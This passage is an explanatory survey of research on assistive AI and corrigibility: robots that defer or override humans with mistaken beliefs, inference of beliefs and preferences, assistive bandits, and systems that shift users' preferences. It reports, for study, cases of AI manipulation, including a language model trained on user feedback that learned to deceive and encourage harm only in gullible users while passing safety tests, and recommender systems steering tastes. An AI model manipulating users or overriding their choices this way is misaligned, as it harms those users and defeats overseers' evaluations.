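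In a comment on the 2022 post, Gleave replies that people want an assistant that asks only when it is unsure, and that this is safe if its uncertainty is calibrated. He agrees that a wrong model brings the problem back. A robot convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may dismiss her request for chocolate as a bias. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about whether anyone can specify a good enough prior. Without one, the robot's uncertainty protects the human only until the robot becomes confident in something false.

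### Deference as a separate goal

Some recent proposals do not rely on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot five utility functions instead of one. They reward deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and doing the task. The weights are so far apart that no gain in a lower-ranked goal can compensate for a loss in a higher-ranked one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours utilities with such priorities, but still requires uncertainty.

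A robot that ranks deference above its task has a reason to wait even when it is certain that it knows best. *Core Safety Values* proves that its robot defers in a one-round version of the partially observable game. The paper also bounds the probability of a safety violation over many rounds, and the bound holds even if the robot has learned each utility function with a small error.

Putting deference first can make the robot less useful. In the File Deletion Game, a robot that always waits earns 1 instead of 7/4, unless it can tell the human which type of code it has. The guarantee also holds only for small errors in the learned utilities. A reversed sign in the deference term would be a large error, so engineers would still have to check that term separately, as Carey recommends for the shutdown module.

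## A human who is wrong about how the world works

A person who overrules a robot may share its goal and see the same situation, but misjudge what will happen next. A driver might take over from a self-driving car because she thinks the fast lane is far more dangerous than it is. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies this case. The human and robot both see the whole state and share a reward function that both know from the start, but they have different transition models, and the robot's is correct.

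### One reward, two forecasts

A multi-view decision process is a Markov game in which the players share one reward function, with values between 0 and 1, but have separate transition models, TH for the human and TR for the robot. Each player uses its own model to calculate the expected total reward, uH or uR, of a pair of policies, so they can disagree about which policies are best despite sharing a reward function.

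The robot first commits to a policy πR, and the human learns what it is. She then plays her best response according to her own model:

B(πR) = the policy πH that maximises uH(πR, πH).

The robot chooses πR to maximise uR(πR, B(πR)), so it judges the result by the correct model but predicts the human's behaviour with her own model. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Dimitrakakis and colleagues see the best response as the behaviour a person would arrive at after getting used to the robot, without claiming that people calculate it.

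Suppose a car can drive in one of three lanes. An accident subtracts 20 from the value of the trip, and the driver thinks accidents are 25 times as likely as they really are.

| Lane | Value without an accident | True accident probability | True expected value | Expected value in her eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1% | 9.80 | 5.00 |
| Middle | 9 | 0.4% | 8.92 | 7.00 |
| Slow | 8 | 0.1% | 7.98 | 7.50 |

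She can take over at any time, but the effort lowers the value of the trip by 1. If the car picks the fast lane, she moves it to the slow lane, because she expects 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 from switching and only 5 from staying. The trip is then actually worth 6.98. If the car picks the middle lane, she expects 7 from staying, which is more than 6.5, so she leaves it alone and the trip is worth 8.92. The car should therefore use the middle lane, although neither of them considers it the best one.

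If she has to decide whether to take over before she sees which lane the car has picked, the car can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it uses the fast lane on just under a quarter of trips and the middle lane on the rest, she won't take over, and it will average about 9.14.

### How much each player can change

To measure how much is at stake in such a disagreement, Dimitrakakis and colleagues define a player's influence in a state as the largest change in the next state's probabilities that the player can cause by switching actions, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Influence depends on whose transition model one uses. Suppose a robot can carry a cup to a table slowly, with a 1% chance of breaking it, or quickly, with a 5% chance. If the human thinks the quick option has a 30% chance of breaking the cup, the robot's influence is 0.08 under the true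 model and 0.58 under hers.

Now consider a robot that ignores the disagreement. It works out the pair of policies that would be best if she shared its model, and follows its half of the pair. Compared with that ideal pair, it loses at most

2γd / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the largest gap between TH and TR for any state and pair of actions. The bound is easy to derive. For any fixed pair of policies, the two models' forecasts of the total reward differ by at most γd / (1 − γ)². This error can count twice, because she may underrate the ideal pair by that much and overrate the response she prefers by the same amount.

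The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.95, the value used in the paper's experiments, it equals 760d, but no policy can earn more than 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 in total. The bound is uninformative once d exceeds about 0.026. With two possible outcomes, this value of d corresponds to a disagreement of 1.3 percentage points about the probability of each. The driver puts the accident risk in the fast lane at 25% instead of 1%, so d is at least 0.48 and the bound is at least about 365.

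A second bound replaces d with the difference between what the robot expects her to do and what she does, weighted by her true influence. This bound is more informative, because a false belief that does not change her actions does no harm. If she overrates the danger of every lane but still leaves the car in the fast lane, the loss is zero however large d is. But the same bound applies to a robot that knows her model, so it does not show that knowing her model helps.

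A separate theorem gives a condition under which it is guaranteed to help. The robot treats her response to its original policy as fixed, finds its best reply, and shifts towards that reply only as far as it can without changing what she does. It can shift further if she thinks its actions matter little, and it gains more if they actually matter a lot. In the example of carrying a cup quickly or slowly, she thinks the robot's actions matter a lot when they actually matter little, so even a small shift could change what she does.

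The paper's reviewers for NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that published it, liked the problem but were less convinced by these results. One could not tell how tight the bounds were, and another was unsure whether they were trivial.

### Why the state is not enough

In an MDP, the best action depends only on the current state. Here it can also depend on earlier states and actions, because the human's current action depends on everything the robot has committed to do later.

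Suppose the driver can take over before a bridge but not on it. She overestimates the danger of crossing it quickly, and will take a long detour unless the car has committed to crossing slowly. The car should make that commitment and keep it. Crossing quickly would be better once the car is on the bridge, but if it had planned to do that, she would have taken the detour. A car that joins the road at the bridge is in the same state but should cross quickly, because it has no earlier decision of hers to influence.

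Planning is Markov only if the state includes the robot's whole plan for the remaining steps, and there are far too many plans to list. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that finding the best plan for the robot to commit to is NP-hard. In their proof, they rewrite any game between two players with different rewards as a game with one shared reward and two transition models. For example, two people who want to eat at different restaurants can behave just like two people who both want the best meal but disagree about where to find it.

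Their practical algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each action the human could take, it looks for the best action probabilities for the robot that would lead her to choose it, then keeps the best of these solutions. The algorithm is efficient but approximate, and it doesn't guarantee how close the result is to the optimum. It also assumes that the robot will do what is best at each later step, so it would miss the commitment to cross the bridge slowly.

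### Lanes, food and shelter

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm in intervention games, in which the human can either accept the robot's action or override it for a penalty. One can turn any MDP into such a game. The first game is set on a highway where the faster lanes are riskier, and the human overestimates the risk of accidents, by a factor of 25 in the main setting. In the second game, the players search for food on a grid of 25 squares while maintaining a shelter that may collapse. The human overestimates the game's probabilities and thinks diagonal moves are more likely to go wrong than they are.

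The ranking of policies at low override costs was the same as in the three-lane example:

| What the robot does | Result in the three-lane example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with a human who has the correct model | Fast lane | 9.80 |
| Knows her mistaken model and plans around it | Middle lane | 8.92 |
| Adopts her mistaken model | Slow lane | 7.98 |
| Wrongly assumes that she has the correct model | Fast lane, then she moves to the slow lane | 6.98 |

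The last two rows show why a robot that assumes the human is right about the world, and therefore agrees with the robot, can do worse than one that adopts her errors. Both cars end up in the slow lane, but she has to take over from the first robot to get there. As the penalty for overriding increased, the human overrode less often, and every policy except the one that adopts her model approached the ideal. In the three-lane example, she would leave the car in the fast lane if the penalty for taking over were above 2.5.

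Policies that could randomise did slightly better than deterministic ones, and fixed policies did about as well as policies that changed over time. In the highway game, a single parameter set both the penalty for driving slowly and the penalty for overriding, so the results cannot separate their effects. More importantly, all the humans were simulated and followed exactly the mistaken model the robot attributed to them. One reviewer called the experiments cursory.

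Real robots would have only a rough idea of what people believe, but that may be enough for them to help. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that the robot could help even when it was wrong about the human's model. In the three-lane example, the middle lane is the car's best fixed choice whether the human overestimates the risk of an accident by a factor of 17 or 33.

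Knowing more about her response does not always help the robot, either. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies a game in which the leader learns more about the follower partway through, and both then plan again. It proves that a leader who starts with the wrong idea of the follower can do better over the whole game than one who was right from the beginning. In a multi-view process, knowing her model cannot hurt the robot, but only because the robot commits to one plan and never revises it.

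### Learning what she believes

A robot could try to infer the human's transition model, TH, from her behaviour. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a program that observes her on tasks whose rewards it knows and finds the TH that makes her actions most probable. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and calculates the value of each action with TH. The program can't learn TH by recording what happened after each action, because the outcomes show how the world works rather than what she expected.

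One task is not enough to infer TH, the human's beliefs about what her actions do. If the program sees her steer towards only one target, it can explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every action leads straight there. With several targets, the same TH has to explain different choices, which rules out that explanation. The program can also narrow the possibilities by assuming that she has only confused the available actions, so that she expects each one to do what another does in reality.

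Reddy and colleagues scrambled a simulated user's beliefs about what four direction buttons did on a grid of 49 squares. The program recovered those beliefs accurately, especially when the user's confusion was the same on every square. Another simulated user, moving an object towards a target, kept overshooting because she ignored inertia. The program correctly inferred that she thought the arrow keys set the object's speed instead of its acceleration.

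Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The physics model that best explained their play ran slower than the real game and so had weaker forces. The program used this model to predict where a player expected each key press to take the craft. It could then help without needing to know where the player wanted to land, by firing whichever thruster would come closest to the expected result under the real physics.

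Each participant played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, in varying order. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (both p < 0.0001). Their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" was 5.25 on a seven-point scale with help, compared with 2.75 without.

The study shows that the help worked, but it is weaker evidence that the program had correctly inferred what players believed. The study compared the help only with no help, and the assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, so gentler controls alone might have produced some of the improvement. Players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also have looked as if they expected a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

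False beliefs can also come from forgetting. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate a user who knows how the world works but may forget what she has seen. She has to look at an object in one room of a maze and then walk to the matching exit. If her memory is moderately poor, she looks at the object for longer, and if it is worse, she goes back to check. An observer who assumed her memory was perfect might conclude that she liked the room.

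Their program estimated how fast she forgot, and reduced its initial error by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind forgetful ones of what they had seen, and more often tell the most forgetful ones where to go. All the users were simulated, and the program was programmed with the kind of forgetting to look for. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) reports success at the related task of watching a person to infer what she believes about the current state of a household. It assumes that she sees and recognises objects just as the robot does.

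### A wrong belief or an unusual preference?

Reddy and colleagues' program infers what the human believes from her behaviour, given what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring what she wants on the assumption that her beliefs are known. If both are unknown, her behaviour may not provide enough information to separate them.

The driver believes that accidents are 25 times as likely as they really are, and counts each one as a loss of 20. Another driver knows the true probabilities but counts an accident as a loss of 500. For both drivers, the three lanes have expected values of 5, 7 and 7.5. They will therefore make the same choices between lanes, and if they are Boltzmann-rational, they will make mistakes equally often. A robot could watch them drive for years in these conditions and still not be able to tell which driver was which.

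A robot that assumes the first driver has the correct transition model will infer a loss of 500. It would then give up as much as 5 units of value to remove a 1% risk of an accident, although removing that risk is worth only 0.2 to her.

People notice the same ambiguity. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) asked people to explain why someone had walked to a particular restaurant. Their most common explanations included both false beliefs and preferences.

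Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. They prove that if the assumed transition model differs at all from the one the human uses, the error can reach 0.5 for some reward functions. By contrast, a robot that has seen her entire policy can be wrong about β and still rank all policies correctly. The 0.5 result is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones that depend on the next state in complicated ways. A designer who can rule out most of these functions beforehand may avoid such large errors, but could also rule out the true one.

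Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the problem more general. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour her planner, which includes her biases and false beliefs. If nothing is known about the planner, every reward function fits every behaviour. At least three absurd explanations are always available:

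- She wants nothing in particular and would act this way whatever her reward was.
- She values each action she takes for its own sake, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always chooses the worst action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule these out, because each needs little more than a description of her behaviour. They also argue, though they do not prove, that a sensible account of her values and biases is more complex. And for any sensible account, there is another of about the same complexity in which both her reward function and her planning are reversed. In the reversed account, the cautious driver wants accidents but consistently chooses actions that prevent them.

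They conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable preference or a reasonable mistake, which it cannot get from observation alone. To tell the two drivers apart, the robot could sensibly ask the driver how often she thinks accidents happen, or show her the statistics. If she accepts the fast lane after seeing the statistics, she was probably mistaken about the risk. But this test relies on further assumptions about her planner, namely that she answers honestly and learns from evidence.

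Reddy and colleagues make the additional assumption that the rewards of the training tasks are known. In their simulations, learning rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning beliefs first on tasks with known rewards and then learning rewards on new tasks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also takes the reward as given and leaves joint inference to future work. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the alternatives are to assume a model of how people behave or to learn one from data.

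### Instructions from a mistaken human

A person's false beliefs matter even if she tells the robot what to do instead of showing it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes someone who writes a reward function for a robot with two switches. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but she has confused them. Any reward function she thinks is correct will make the robot press the unsafe switch, so no reward function works in both her model and the real world.

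This example depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe state would work in both models, but the paper's reward function covers only states in which the robot acts, and it takes no action in the safe state. The lesson is still useful in practice because people often reward a method when they care about its result.

Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the robot recover the person's expectations, meaning the states she wants it to reach or avoid. The robot first solves the task in her model of the world with the reward she wrote. A state might be a goal if every optimal policy visits it, and might be forbidden if no optimal policy does. The robot then looks for a policy that, in the real world, reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If there is none, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict.

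In five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence of a single true one, asked no questions but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. No people took part in the experiments. The robot received correct answers and knew the person's mistaken model exactly. In practice, it would first need a method like Reddy and colleagues' to learn what the person believes.

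### Who decides that the robot is right?

The multi-view decision process defines the robot's model as the correct one. A car that steers its driver towards a lane she thinks is too dangerous helps her only if its model is in fact correct. If accidents are 25 times as likely as the car calculates, the middle lane is worth 7 and the slow lane 7.5, and the car has used her reluctance to take over to keep her in the middle lane.

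The same happens if the car estimates the accident risk correctly but misjudges the driver. Moving from the slow lane to the middle lane gains 0.94 for the driver who overestimates the risk, but loses 0.5 for the driver who knows the risk and counts an accident as a loss of 500. Both drivers behave identically, so the car cannot tell from their driving whether changing lanes corrects a mistake or overrides a preference.

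Dimitrakakis and colleagues do not address this objection directly. Their case for steering rests on the shared reward and on examples of well-known human biases, such as giving too much weight to rare events. They propose estimating the human's model as future work, but they do not propose checking the robot's. Intervention games do contain one safeguard. In the three-lane example, the car can never make the driver worse off, by her own estimate, than taking over would. Her expected loss compared with her favourite lane is therefore at most the override penalty of 1, and a lower penalty would limit the car's steering further.

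To distinguish help from manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a robot manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves those preferences very badly. A car that avoids situations where she would mistakenly override it does the opposite. But applying this definition requires knowing her reward function, which her behaviour leaves uncertain.

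A robot can also help someone with false beliefs by giving her information or advice instead of steering her. The multi-view model has no messages, so the car cannot show the driver the accident statistics and let her object if they are wrong. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) studies an assistant that starts without knowing a person's reward function or biases, gives her advice, and leaves the decision to her. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it significantly outperformed assistants that first learned her preferences and then decided for her. It did better still when it also inferred her biases.

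## A human who is still learning her preferences, or whose preferences change

People are often unsure what they want, unlike a driver who misjudges the danger of the fast lane but knows how much she would mind an accident. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who has to find out what she likes by trying things. Her tastes stay fixed in this model. If they change, and especially if the robot can change them, it becomes unclear which of her preferences the robot should serve.

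### Finding out what she likes

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, and the options are called arms. In the assistive version, two players make the choice together. In each round:

1. The human requests an option, based on what she has tried so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The robot sees her request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
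3. Both see which option the robot picked, but only she receives and sees the reward.

The robot tries to minimise total regret, which is the sum of μ* − μ(a) over all rounds. Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(a) is the average reward of the option picked.

Suppose a robot makes her a cup of tea every morning. She knows black tea well and enjoys it half the time. She has never tried green tea, which she would enjoy 70% of the time. A cup she enjoys is worth 1 and any other cup is worth 0, so every black tea adds 0.2 to the regret.

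A robot can easily help a person who knows her taste and only occasionally misspeaks. Suppose she asks for green tea on 80% of mornings, independently each time, and the robot makes whichever tea she has requested most often so far. A bound proved by Chan and colleagues implies that the total expected regret is at most 1, equivalent to five cups of the wrong tea, however many years this continues. No such constant bound is possible in general if she has to learn her taste, because the expected regret of any strategy in an ordinary bandit grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and a robot that never sees the rewards cannot do better.

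The same robot can fail badly if she is still learning her preferences. Suppose she asks for green tea on the first morning, and after that for whichever tea has the better average so far. With probability 0.3 the first cup disappoints her, so her average for green tea is 0 and she asks for black from then on. If the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest request, it then makes black tea forever. The expected regret never falls below 0.06 per morning, and the robot treats each new request as further evidence that she prefers black.

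The remedy is for the robot to make each tea occasionally, regardless of what she asks for, at longer and longer intervals. If it makes green tea on mornings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, she drinks at least 11 cups of it in the first 1,024 mornings. Her averages become accurate, she comes to request the better tea, and the forced cups become too rare to matter. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot brings average regret to zero for any human who requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other option.

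### A poor learner who is easy to help

Chan and colleagues show that a person who learns better on her own does not always do better with help. They use a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, in which a person asks for the same tea again if she enjoyed the last cup, and for the other one if she didn't.

On her own, she does poorly with this rule. She switches away from green tea after 30% of cups and from black tea after 50%, so in the long run she drinks green on 62.5% of mornings. Her long-run regret is 0.075 per morning, and it never falls because she bases each choice on only one cup.

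If the robot knows her rule, it can tell from each request whether she enjoyed the previous drink. For example, after the robot makes green tea, she asks for green again if she enjoyed it and for black if she didn't. The robot therefore knows every reward and can follow the best possible learning strategy, treating her requests as information instead of orders. The proof covers any number of options, provided that each reward is either 0 or 1.

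What matters is how much her requests reveal. If the robot picks a wrong option with probability at most f, then her requests must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which of the N options is best. With 16 teas and an error rate of 5%, that is 2.8 bits. Someone who quietly works out her favourite, but whose requests are noisy, may convey too little for the robot to improve on her choices.

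Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated humans who chose among four options for 50 rounds. They trained a separate neural network to help each of five kinds of learner, and another to help a human who already knows her preferences but sometimes makes mistakes. The table shows how much the robot's help raised or lowered each learner's total reward.

| How she learns | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she knows her preferences |
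|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option with the probability that it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right robot, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the near-optimal learner achieved alone. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help than alone. A robot could have matched her solo result by doing whatever she asked, but the training found only approximately optimal policies. Across the strategies tested, regret with help tended to be lower when the learner's early choices revealed more about the best option (r = −0.82).

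The right-hand column shows a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which normally assumes that people know what they want. For three of the five learners, a robot that made this assumption had a worse estimate of the rewards after five choices than before it saw any. Even a robot that accounted for the human's learning could do harm if it assumed the wrong learning strategy. The learner in the first row, for example, gained only from the robot trained for her.

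In another version of the game, the robot decides each round whether to pick an option itself or let her pick. The trained robot first tried the options evenly so that she could form an opinion, then let her choose in order to see what she liked, and finally stuck with her apparent favourite. A robot trained for someone who knows her preferences skipped the first stage. Win-stay-lose-shift was also less appealing in this version, because the robot could learn from her choices only when it let her choose.

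No people took part, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real learners are more complicated than these strategies. The model also doesn't penalize the robot for overruling a request, but the joystick users who complained that the robot arm had a mind of its own might object to being served green tea after asking for black.

### When the system can change what he wants

The tea drinker discovers a taste she already has. A robot that keeps serving green tea could also give her a taste for it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which the transition model moves the reward parameter as well as the state:

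T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Here θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she judges an action, such as her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function Rθ(s, a, s′), which also assigns rewards to actions taken while she has a different θ. She can therefore object now to being manipulated in the future, even if she would be happy about it then. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system is given all the reward functions and how θ changes, so the difficulties that follow don't come from missing information about what she wants.

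In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two selves judge the system's actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. He starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100, but each later one scores 100. Over h steps, influencing him throughout earns −100 + 100(h − 1), and leaving him alone earns 10h. With two steps, these totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three steps they are 100 and 30, and with ten steps they are 800 and 100. The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, although he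 would have objected at the start.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are scored in nearly this way, because their reward counts clicks and other engagement as they happen. Such a system can learn to change users' tastes simply because those tastes are part of the environment and affect its reward.

One possible fix is for the system to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. It then leaves natural Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he drifted back to his natural state, it would ignore his objections and influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because influenced Bob will ask to stay as he is.

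Scoring by a person's initial preferences can even lead a system to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores by his initial preferences persuades him to take up poetry and keeps him at it, even though he rates every step at −10 once his preferences have changed.

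### Whose verdict counts

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every θ that the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his natural self wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while his influenced self wants it to always show them.

Adding θ to the state makes the transitions Markov, but the designer still has to choose a single reward for showing natural Bob a conspiracy theory, which his two selves value at −100 and 100. Scoring each action by the preferences Bob has at the time led the system to influence him, so that rule is not neutral, although it looks so. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole histories can be turned into an ordinary MDP by storing the history in the state. The MDP formalism can therefore express any of these rules without favouring one.

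Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with exactly the same structure as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with energised Diana and with natural Bob. Any scoring rule that uses only the states, transitions and rewards must treat both cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong by that standard.

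The fact that 800 is more than 100 shows that Bob is better off influenced only if a point means the same to both of his selves. If natural Bob knew how the system used his ratings, he could stop it at ten steps by rating the first conspiracy theory below −800. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and the escalation would have no end.

Adding up momentary satisfaction can go wrong even when a person ranks the options the same way before and after her preferences change. Suppose a reader rates news at 1 and gossip at 0, but gossip permanently makes her easier to please, so that she rates them at 10 and 9. She prefers news in both cases. A system that scores each step by her preferences at that step and plans three steps ahead will still serve gossip first and then news twice, for a total of 20 instead of the 3 it would get from serving only news.

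### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans more than two steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | What judges each step | Influences Bob? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His preferences at that step | Yes | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | His preferences at the end | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
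| Initial reward | His preferences at the start | No | Locks preferences in, or serves them at the expense of his later self |
| Natural shifts | The preferences he would probably have had without the system | No | Cannot aim at better preferences than those, and can still influence him |
| Constrained real-time reward | His preferences at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
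| Myopic reward | His preferences at that step, with no planning ahead | No | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One θ that the designer considers correct | Depends on the θ | Someone has to choose the θ |
| ParetoUD | Every θ he could come to have | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

Final reward permits manipulation the most. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 by his new standards, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues consider RLHF for language models similar to this objective, because people judge a response after reading it and the response may have swayed them. They stress that such comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions.

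Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, but three of those fail in other examples. Under initial reward, natural shifts and myopic reward, the system pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait to a reader who enjoys it at first but then stops trusting the whole feed. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both mistakes, but under either one the system never nudges Diana.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, requires a policy to be "unambiguously desirable":

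EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every θ,

where EUθ is the expected total reward as θ judges it and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any θ without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. With Bob, nothing but inaction passes, because his natural self counts every conspiracy theory as a loss. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

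The test also requires a definition of "doing nothing", but a news feed always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Planning less far ahead

Bob would be safe from a system that planned at most two steps ahead, and some researchers have proposed short horizons as a general safeguard. A shorter horizon helps because the system cannot learn a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon, and it has less time to make up the reward that influence loses at first.

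The second effect makes long horizons risky for real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two sets of preferences, predictable transitions and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss is fixed and the gain grows with every step. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points and then gains 0.1 per step makes up the loss after 10,000 steps.

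But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does. A system that optimizes only one step ahead serves clickbait because its objective excludes the reader's later disillusionment. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

There may not be a single horizon threshold to stay below. In one constructed example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing the person gives -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer would need to know how the reward from each kind of influence changes over time, and a real system can influence people in many ways at once.

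### Do trained systems shift what people want?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the test closest to Bob's case, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

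Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, since few people would reward bad advice so readily, so they varied the share of susceptible users in simulated therapy conversations. Even when only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged such behaviour only in them. It behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would show little wrong.

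Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but raised the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The therapy model mostly exploited desires users already had, so it is an example of bad scoring more than of changed preferences.

Experiments show that conversations with AI can shift people's preferences, whether or not anyone trained the AI to do so. In laboratory experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became significantly more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so these experiments don't show whether the change lasts.

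*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who used a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, although they spent as much time with others as before. The drop was linked to how closely the AI matched the people in their lives in making them feel understood. When 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, they were most likely to want to continue with the flattering one. A company that optimised for that choice would be using something close to real-time reward, and would select the AI that makes users less satisfied with their other interactions.

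### Helping without a definition of the best

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a correct definition of optimal behaviour for people whose preferences change. But they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants can make trade-offs everyone finds acceptable, as people usually do when they help friends, pupils and patients whose wishes change. People do this without a theory of which of a person's past, present and future selves should prevail. Designers would have to choose between systems that help only where no self objects and systems that rely on contestable judgements about good and bad influence.

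Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this still treats influence too much as a danger to avoid. In their view, influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable", since every teacher, tool and medium has it, and a criterion like ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

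- Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
- She should not regret the outcome, judged by the preferences she ends up with.
- The system may shift her preferences only by a limited amount, and only at a limited speed, compared with a baseline.
- Her factual errors should not grow.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

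These constraints distinguish Bob from Diana because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate, while exercise doesn't do that to hers. But they rely on information that the original model leaves out, and someone has to decide which beliefs count as errors. The constraint on regret would not protect Bob, because he is content after being influenced. The limit on influence would protect him if the baseline were life without the system, but it would also stop Diana's trainer unless the designer used a human trainer as the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that such choices are normative and want designers to make them openly. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

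*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung et al., 2026) goes further and proposes that robots deliberately shape people's states of mind. Its model is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the human's trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction. The robot is rewarded for both progress on the task and her satisfaction, so it might slow down to rebuild her confidence, much as the table-clearing robot started with the bottles.

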